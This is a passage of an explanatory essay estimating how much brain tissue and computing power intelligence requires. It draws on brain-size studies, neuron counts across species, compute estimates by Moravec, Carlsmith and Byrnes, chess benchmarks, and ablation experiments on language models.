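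Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided the publication problem by registering their plan before they analysed the data. They used scans of 13,608 British adults over 40 who took a two-minute test with 13 reasoning questions. After they controlled for sex, age, height and ancestry, the correlation between brain volume and test score was 0.19. Such a short test gives noisy scores, and correcting for the noise raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. Each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two points on an IQ scale. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites another estimate, 0.276 from 18,426 people, but those people came from the same database.

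A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 IQ points above average. People with identical brain volumes would still differ almost as much as people in general, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points instead of 15. Men have much larger brains than women on average, yet Nave and colleagues found only tiny differences between their scores.

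The data cover too narrow a range of sizes to show that much of the brain is unnecessary. Nave's figures imply a standard deviation of about 140 cubic centimetres, so most people are within a fifth of the average volume. The trend can't hold far beyond that range, because it would imply that losing an entire brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres lowers IQ by only about 32 points.

Volume is also a crude measure. Two brains of the same size can have different numbers of neurons and different wiring, and Nave's measure included the fluid. Pietschnig and colleagues doubt that the number of neurons alone explains why some people are more intelligent than others. Experiments within a single species don't settle whether more neurons help. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found evidence that they do in guppies bred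 for different brain sizes, but found no such evidence in laboratory mice.

### Crows and parrots

Differences between species are much larger. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cerebral cortex. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut in its shell and a macaque monkey's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016). Bird brains can hold so many neurons because most of them are small and connect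 only to nearby cells.

*Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives maximums of 3.14 billion neurons in the pallium for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds, but these may be totals for the whole brain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while songbirds have 0.98. If Lewis's figures are totals, the pallium has about 1.9 billion neurons in the parrot with the most neurons and 1.1 billion in the songbird with the most. On either reading, these birds' whole brains have roughly 2.5 to 6 percent as many neurons as a human brain.

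*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists experiments in which members of the crow family made tools, planned for future needs and reasoned about causes. In one, a New Caledonian crow bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. In another, jays stored food in a room where they had previously gone without breakfast. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens matched apes on both kinds of skill.

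Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe pigeons' skill with numbers as comparable to that of monkeys and apes. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, they recorded from single neurons while pigeons had to remember how many items they had seen and pick a match after a delay. Some abilities may need even less brain tissue than a bird has. Caspar and colleagues cite recent studies in which fish with small brains showed abilities comparable to those of primates.

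A bird's neuron may not be equivalent to a mammal's, though. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* notes that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of a mammal's cortex, and suggests that birds may need more neurons to do the same computation. If so, a bird's brain has less computing capacity than its neuron count suggests, which would make the birds' results even more impressive.

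### Elephants, whales and apes

Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people without being far more intelligent, so the total number of neurons does not determine intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in half of one African elephant's brain and doubled the result. The brain had 257 billion neurons and weighed 4.6 kilograms, also about three times the human figure. But 97.5 percent of the neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex had 5.6 billion, a third of the human number, although it weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex. Elephants cooperate and have good long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees at using tools and at recognising themselves in a mirror.

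Whales once seemed an even stronger counterexample, because some estimates gave them at least about as many cortical neurons as people. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) found only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in that species, a quarter of the earlier estimate of 12.8 billion. About 94 percent of the whale's neurons were in its cerebellum. Caspar and colleagues had used the earlier estimates to argue that cortical neuron counts are a poor guide to intelligence, but withdrew that argument after the new count. The new count comes from a single animal, but the fourfold disagreement is a good reason to be cautious about counts that only one method supports.

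| Animal | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Compared with a human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion | 100% |
| Gorilla and orangutan (estimated) | 9 billion | 56% |
| Chimpanzee (estimated) | 8 billion | 50% |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 35% |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion | 20% |
| Parrot with the highest count | 1.9–3.1 billion | 12–20% |
| Macaques and baboons | 1–3 billion | 6–19% |
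| Songbird with the highest count | 1.1–2.2 billion | 7–14% |

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue that the number of neurons in the cortex is the simplest explanation for human abilities. The top of the table fits this, since people have about twice as many cortical neurons as any ape. The birds fit less well. If ravens really match apes in the skills tested, they do so with at most about a quarter as many neurons.

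Someone who has lost the cortex of one hemisphere to surgery probably has about 8 billion cortical neurons left, roughly as many as a chimpanzee. Some of these people can talk and have finished high school, so the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain why humans can do things that chimpanzees can't. The human cortex may be organised differently, and human children also grow up among people who talk to them and teach them.

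Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts "noisy" predictors of what an animal can do. The best evidence that the counts matter comes from a survey of wild birds, cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, which found that birds with more neurons in the pallium are more innovative. Caspar and colleagues accept this result for new ways of feeding, but point out that nobody has shown it for other animals or other abilities.

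### Would evolution keep idle tissue?

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which is evidence against the ten-percent myth and also against smaller amounts of idle tissue. If a tenth of a person's brain were idle but used its share of the energy, it would take up about 2 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. People born without that tissue could survive on less food, and over many generations their descendants should replace everyone else.

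Some evidence suggests that fuel is a constraint on the brain. *Aging*, an article about elephants, reports that elephants and humans independently evolved changes in the proteins that cells use to get energy with oxygen. But both species also live long, so their brains may not be the only reason for the changes.

The argument from energy use is convincing for tissue that does nothing, but tissue can justify its energy use without contributing to abstract thought. The elephant's cerebellum has about 45 neurons for each neuron in the cortex, while the average for other mammals is about 4. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that elephants need the extra neurons to control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and a very sensitive tip. If they are right, more than 200 billion neurons are used for moving and feeling with the trunk, and a machine that only answered questions could do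 without them.

Larger bodies may need more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for about 90 percent of the variation among primates in the number of neurons in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, and about 88 percent among parrots and songbirds. They suspect that some of these neurons handle sensing and movement, which are more demanding in a larger animal. They also say that humans and ravens have about as many neurons as their body weight predicts. But the pattern has large exceptions, such as gorillas, which are heavier than people but have only about half as many cortical neurons. A correlation with body mass also doesn't show what the neurons do, and an animal could use the same neurons for both movement and thought.

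Brain tissue may also be useful for reasons other than processing information. The neuroscientist Paul Manger has proposed that whales evolved large brains to cope with losing heat in water. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put the rate of heat loss in water at 90 times the rate in air. The more common explanation is that whales needed large brains for their complex social lives. The new count makes that somewhat harder to believe, because a minke whale's brain weighs 2.7 kilograms but has far fewer cortical neurons than an ape's.

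Spare tissue could also serve as a safety margin. Pietschnig and colleagues describe the idea of a brain reserve, surplus tissue that protects people from mental decline as they age. Natural selection could favour a reserve that most individuals never use if injury or illness is common enough. A machine would not need the same kind of reserve, because its owner could keep a copy of the program and replace broken parts.

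Evolution also doesn't always produce the most compact design. Parrots and songbirds have twice as many neurons as primates in the same mass of brain, though primates would presumably benefit from a lighter brain. *Bird brains* suggests that the need to fly favoured light brains, although Vanderbilt University's article leaves open whether small neurons came first. So even if every neuron in a human brain is useful, a different arrangement might do the same work with less tissue.

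### From particular abilities to human intelligence

A crow that bends a wire into a hook gives only an upper limit on the brain tissue needed for that task, as does a patient who can still do a task after a brain injury. Less might be enough. The limit also applies only to the task tested. Making a hook doesn't show that a crow could design a bridge or explain to another crow why the hook works.

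Nave and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to compare intelligence between species. They also note that humans don't come first in everything, citing evidence that we are not superior to chimpanzees in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* accepts that birds can do complex thinking without a primate's brain, but warns against concluding that human and animal abilities don't differ.

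Humans differ most from animals with smaller brains in language and in cumulative science, where each generation builds on earlier discoveries. We can't estimate how much tissue these abilities need by adding up the brains of animals that each do one clever thing. A scientist has to combine memory, planning, number and language on the same problem, and nobody knows how much extra tissue, if any, that takes. The smallest brains known to be enough for language are still those of the patients who grew up without a cerebellum or lost the use of half of the cortex.

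## How much computing does it take to do what part of a brain does?

To work out how powerful a machine must be to do the job of part of a brain, we need to know how much computing power can replace a given amount of brain tissue. The most direct way to find out is to choose a well-understood part of the nervous system, write a program that does the same job, and see how fast a computer has to be to run it. Moravec did this for the retina and concluded that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed), or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

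The same method can give anything from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how one describes what the retina does and scales up to the brain. For a single task such as chess, the program matters even more. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, was as fast at chess as a 3-million-MIPS machine, but a later program could match the champion with about 68 MIPS.

### Moravec's retina calculation

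The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million nerve fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each fibre as the output of a detector that watches one small patch of the view for an edge or a movement. He estimated that the retina processes about ten complete images per second. Robot vision programs, some of which he had written himself, took about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

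1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, so his figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does, without simulating each neuron.

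### From the retina to the whole brain

Scaling by volume assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. We could scale by neurons instead. The brain has 100 billion and the retina has 100 million, a ratio of 1,000, so the estimate for the whole brain falls to 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of Moravec's figure.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several ways of scaling up. It is the full report behind Open Philanthropy's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The table applies the report's ratios to Moravec's figure for the retina.

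| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 times | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup> |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Volume or mass | 4,000–100,000 times | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> |
| Synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |

The range for volume is wide because estimates of the retina's size differ. Moravec's ratio implies a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres, but Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 0.4. Synapses are probably the best basis for comparison, and comparing synapses gives Moravec's result or one ten times higher. But the synapse ratio depends on a count of about 1 billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith did not know where that count came from.

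Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons. He assumed that each fibre's output takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats them 100 times per second, not 10, which gave the retina 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second. Estimates of the number of neurons in the brain then ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, so his figure for the whole brain was 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, his method gives 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second.

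Merkle checked this result against the brain's energy use. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 watts for useful signalling. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses at least 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules to travel one millimetre, so all the brain's impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimetres per second. If an impulse crosses about one synapse per millimetre, the brain can perform at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapse operations per second. That is more than 200 times the updated retina figure. Merkle was not surprised by the gap, because he thought a single addition in his retina calculation was a more powerful operation than the signal at one synapse.

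### What is the retina's job?

Moravec's figure depends on his description of what the retina does. As Carlsmith points out, neuroscientists have found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to huge differences in brightness, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

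Researchers have also trained artificial networks to predict the signals that retinal cells send to the brain, and Carlsmith examined two of them. A network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues needs about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s for each output cell if it handles 2,500 cells at once, and one by Batty and colleagues needs about 10<sup>8</sup>. Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each cell. For a million output cells, the networks would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is between a tenth and all of Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Scaling the networks' figures up to the entire brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

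These networks could be too simple, since their developers trained them on small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes. But they could also do far more computing than a machine needs, because they predict the retina's signals in detail, and a robot can see well enough to cross a room without reproducing those signals. Carlsmith gave the high figures little weight. Still, they show that two reasonable descriptions of the same job can lead to computing estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, even for one of the best understood parts of the nervous system.

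### Estimates from synapses and neurons

Carlsmith relied more on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He started with 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses that each receive a spike 0.1 to 1 times per second, or 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. One operation per signal might be enough, and 100 would leave room for complications, which gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He got the same range for calculating when each neuron fires, using models that take between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron.

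He considered two other methods besides this one and the comparison with the retina. One uses the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on how efficient computation can be to set a maximum for the computing required. The other starts from the amount of information that moves around the brain, but he discussed it only briefly and did not check the results.

The mechanistic range could be too low if neurons are more complicated than the models assume. In one study that Carlsmith describes, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. At 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, a whole brain would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

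But modelling parts in detail can also greatly overestimate the computing needed to do what they do. Someone who did not understand a V100 graphics chip might count one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors a billion times per second, once per clock tick. They would estimate 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Carlsmith found the reasons to expect a lower figure for the brain more convincing than those to expect a higher one.

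He also thought a machine would not have to match the whole brain for many tasks, perhaps including language and scientific reasoning. But he wanted a figure that covers everything a person can do, and he expected some tasks to need most of the brain. He therefore did not lower his estimate to exclude the cerebellum, although some people live without one. He also doubted that leaving out unnecessary parts would lower the total by as much as a factor of ten.

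The AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asked how much computing power a machine would need to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build such a machine. He preferred the lower counts of synapses and spikes, which give 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second, and allowed one operation for each signal. He called 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understood what the neurons achieve could write code that does it more directly. He guessed that this might reduce the computing needed by another factor of 100, but didn't justify the number.

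Very little of the difference between Byrnes's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from leaving out parts of the brain. Byrnes leaves out the brain's computing for things like smell, but thinks this lowers the total by only "a factor of 2 or something". He suspects that the cerebellum mainly compensates for slow nerve signals, a problem computers don't have. But removing it would barely lower his estimate, because his method counts signals at synapses rather than neurons.

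An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so Byrnes gave a 75 percent probability that a computer with one such card would be enough. His argument about memory is weaker. He first estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times per second. In June 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of a man who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. The new limit is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the computer, but he kept his headline estimate. If a machine needed a byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the card would take 100 seconds to read all the bytes once.

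In December 2025 Byrnes added an example to support the idea that imitating a machine's parts takes more computing than doing its job. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to get his program to run at full speed on a computer a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, programs that took shortcuts had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers, with occasional flaws. The example makes the principle convincing, but it can't show how much computing would be saved for a brain, because nobody yet knows which shortcuts would preserve human abilities.

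### Vision and language

The cerebral cortex is a better test than the retina because it does more of what people mean by thinking. Carlsmith compared the visual cortex with artificial networks that recognise objects in photographs. A rough version of this comparison uses ResNet-152, which takes about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify one picture. At ten pictures per second, it needs about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. If the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, as Open Philanthropy estimates, scaling up by neuron count gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain.

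Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 percent of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. If neurons are spread evenly, the visual cortex has about 3 percent of the brain's neurons, which is within Open Philanthropy's range. On that assumption, the estimate for the whole brain is 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s.

But the visual cortex does more than name the object in a picture. It also helps a person judge distances, follow moving things and reach for a cup. If the whole brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and every neuron contributes equally, the visual cortex does 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ResNet-152. Nobody knows whether those other abilities account for the difference, so Carlsmith treated such comparisons as only weak evidence that his range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is not far too low.

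Byrnes made a similar comparison for language. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, can do. If the whole cortex is equivalent to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, that tenth does 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per thought. He estimated that one pass forward and back through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, a tenth as many. The forward pass alone takes about that many, at two operations for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Since the backward pass is needed only for learning, his ratio is about right for a model in use.

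The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought about language, and Byrnes offered it only as a vague analogy. GPT-3 produces one word or part of a word per pass, and it made mistakes that few adults would make. Still, the fact that GPT-3 wrote fluent English with so little computing is evidence that language needs far less than Carlsmith's upper figures.

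### Chess

Chess is the clearest example of a single task, because rating systems measure how well both people and programs play. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 480 chips designed for chess. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to process moves as fast, about a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain.

Moravec wrote that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess "with an efficiency of 1/30". That does not mean Kasparov used only a thirtieth of his brain. He could have used all of it and still played no better than a machine with a thirtieth of its power. Moravec offered the plausibility of this figure as support for his estimate of 100 million MIPS, but this is weak evidence. An estimate of a billion MIPS would have implied an efficiency of about 1/300, which is hardly less plausible for a brain that did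 not evolve to play chess.

Later programs need far less computing power. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs. He imitated older computers by limiting the number of positions it could examine, and used published speed tests to work out what kind of computer each limit corresponded to. He measured its strength in 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2,850 at about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop computer.

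The table compares both programs with Moravec's estimate for the whole brain and with the lower one that comes from scaling by neurons.

| Program | Speed | Share of 100 million MIPS | Share of 1 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 3 million MIPS | 3% | 300% |
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level | 68 MIPS | 0.00007% | 0.007% |

Stockfish needed about 44,000 times less computing power than Deep Blue. Some of that gap may come from converting the speed of Deep Blue's special chess chips into MIPS. Hippke compared Stockfish with other programs for home computers and found that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also gave Stockfish the same amount of memory at every speed, which may be more than a computer from 1994 could have had. Even if the true requirement is ten times higher than 68 MIPS, it is still a tiny fraction of either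 estimate for the brain.

These fractions don't show how much of his brain Kasparov used. At 0.00007 percent, he would have played with fewer than 60,000 neurons, little more than half the number Moravec gives for a housefly. On the lower estimate for the brain, he would have needed three brains in 1997. The fraction fell because Stockfish was a better program, not because Kasparov's brain changed, so it measures the program as much as the brain.

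A brain also can't run the program that lets a computer play chess with so little computing. Moravec estimates that a person doing general calculations carries out less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. A 68-MIPS computer carries out about 12 billion instructions in three minutes. A person working through them by hand would take more than 380 years to choose a move. Human players have to rely on what their neurons do well, such as recognising familiar patterns, and that may take a large part of the brain.

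Different programs also need different amounts of computing power for the same task. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses an artificial network, needed about twice as much as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. But Byrnes estimates that a network of this kind needs fewer than 50 million parameters to play better than any person, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

### Why some tasks need so much less than others

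Computers need much less computing power for chess than for vision, even though people see without effort and take years to learn chess. In 1998 Moravec judged that a robot needed about 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find solid objects in a cluttered scene. Stockfish plays chess at Kasparov's level with less than 100 MIPS. Arithmetic is a more extreme case, because a person whose brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second can deliberately carry out less than one per second.

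It is easier to build machines that reason formally than machines that see and move as well as people do. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. In an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil writes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had much longer to improve old skills than new ones. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw badly or moved clumsily died sooner or left fewer young. Our ancestors depended on chess or long division for at most a tiny part of that time.

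Erdil argues that evolution refines a skill thoroughly only if the skill is old and makes a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it if the rest of its species is bad at it. That would explain why computers exchange information far faster than people can.

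He also explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. We tend to think a task is easy if everyone does it about equally well, and evolution has made nearly everyone good at walking and recognising objects. Mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as ordinary ones. Erdil suggests that machines will probably take over a task relatively early if the best people are far better at it than the average person after the same amount of practice.

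On that basis, Erdil expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, much of software engineering, and arts such as writing and composing before most other work. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be hard to replace because their work depends on perception and skilled movement. He called all of this speculative.

The paradox is about what engineers find hard to build, which differs slightly from how much computing a finished machine needs, but the evolutionary explanation applies to both. If evolution has made the brain's circuits for vision and movement very efficient, a program can't do the same job with much less computing. The brain does arithmetic with circuits that evolved for something else, so a purpose-built program can do it with almost no computing power. Seeing, moving and handling objects are therefore the parts of human intelligence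 most likely to keep needing a lot of computing.

Even those skills may take less computation on a computer than in a brain. Brains evolved with slow, unreliable cells, and Carlsmith notes that they also had to stay small and use few resources, and that evolution could not redesign them from scratch. Engineers have fewer of these constraints.

It is harder to judge how well science uses the human brain. Science is as recent as chess, but a scientist has to draw on far more knowledge and cannot simply search through a list of legal moves. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that science clearly makes better use of human brains than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. Christiano thought it conceivable that an intelligence no greater than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would do them much better than people.

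## How much of an artificial network does a task need?

Some of the largest language models use only about 5 percent of their parameters for each word they produce. Researchers can remove a large part of a trained network before its test scores fall much, and newer models match the scores of older ones with far fewer parameters. These findings suggest that a single task needs only part of a network. But a model has to store all its parameters even if it uses few of them at a time, and smaller models hold fewer facts.

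Artificial networks allow experiments that nobody can do on a human brain. A researcher can switch off exactly the parts of a network they choose, test the network, and switch those parts back on. The remaining parts don't reorganise unless someone trains the network further.

### Parameters and synapses

People who compare networks with brains usually treat a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse, because both determine how strongly one unit affects another. The resemblance is rough, partly because a parameter normally stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse keeps changing. A cortical neuron is also more complex than a network unit, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate one such neuron. Finally, an ordinary network uses all its parameters for every word, whereas a synapse carries a signal only when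 the neuron before it fires.

Even a very large model, with a trillion parameters, has only about 1 percent as many parameters as the brain has synapses, or 0.1 percent by the higher synapse estimate.

We can't convert a share of a network into a share of a brain. If a language model needs 5 percent of its parameters for some task, a person might need much more or much less than 5 percent of their synapses for it. The network experiments are more useful for testing the argument's assumptions, such as the idea that a task doesn't need the parts that are inactive during it.

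### Mixture of experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, called a dense model, every parameter in a layer helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of the layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them. For each token, the layer works as follows:

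1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score, which depends on the token and its context.
2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores. In Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI, it selects 4 of 128.
3. Only the selected experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, usually giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

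The table compares this model with two larger ones, using figures from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5% |

Mistral Small 4 runs 3 percent of its experts but 5 percent of its parameters, because other parts of the network process every token.

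The selection changes from one token to the next. If the router chose 4 of the 128 experts at random each time, 100 tokens would use about 96 percent of the experts in a layer. Real routers don't choose at random, but a paragraph can still use much more of the network, or of the brain, than any one word in it.

Running only a few experts for each token saves a lot of arithmetic but no storage. At two operations per active parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, could do the arithmetic for about 800 tokens per second. But the model's parameters take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each, and the card's 24 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 1 percent of them.

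This design also reduces training compute, since each token of the training text passes through only a few experts. But developers still have to train every expert, because one trained on too little text would be of little use when the router selected it.

Idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model still add to the facts it stores. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores, and active parameters for only 41 percent. An expert that is idle during one question probably holds facts used to answer another.

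### Switching off parts of a trained network

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues borrowed a method from brain scanning to look for the parts of a model that handle language. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, recorded the activity of the units that carry information from one layer to the next, and picked the units that responded most strongly to the real sentences. One model with 8 billion parameters has 131,072 such units, so the top 1 percent is about 1,300.

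Five of the models normally completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of language units, the models produced fragments such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen units instead, four of the five models still gave the usual ending, and the fifth wrote about a lazy lamb.

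Much smaller cuts also did damage. Across ten models, switching off the top 0.125 percent of language units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 for the same number of randomly chosen units.

This experiment could not show whether the models' other abilities survived, because a language model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails whatever the question is about.

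They also looked for units that handle difficult reasoning or thoughts about other people's beliefs, and found them in only some of the models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the search in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They looked for mathematics units by comparing activity during hard and easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning units by comparing activity during ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs.

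The method failed. Switching off the 1 percent of units that responded most did no more harm than switching off random ones. On a set of mathematics problems, switching off the units that responded least did more harm than either. Social reasoning also depended more on the units picked for mathematics than on those picked for social reasoning. The small number of stories may explain some of this, but the result is a clear reason not to infer how much a task needs a unit from how active the unit is. A forecaster who uses brain scans to estimate how much of the brain a task needs makes the same inference.

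Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had more success because they selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they calculated

importance = (activity on the original problem − activity on the altered problem) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

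If a neuron's activity is 0.8 on one problem and 0.3 on the other, and each unit of activity shifts the model's preference for the right answer by 2, its importance is (0.8 − 0.3) × 2 = 1. A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, even if that activity is high, because it can't be what distinguishes them.

Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task with those neurons' activity on the altered problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. Before the replacement, the models' average accuracy was 81 to 85 percent in each of the four groups of tasks.

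| Neurons selected for | Number of tasks | Loss on similar tasks, in percentage points | Loss on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss across all 580 pairs of similar tasks was 25.9 points, but this mostly reflects the 380 pairs from arithmetic, logic and code. The average is about 19 points if all four groups count equally. Giving the neurons values from a different problem could also add wrong information instead of only removing information, but the researchers got similar results when they set the neurons to zero.

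In these models, language and reasoning relied on partly different neurons. Without the neurons selected for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Han's selection was narrower than AlKhamissi's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Han selected neurons that determine the choice between, say, "man" and "men", while AlKhamissi included any unit that responds more to sentences than to gibberish.

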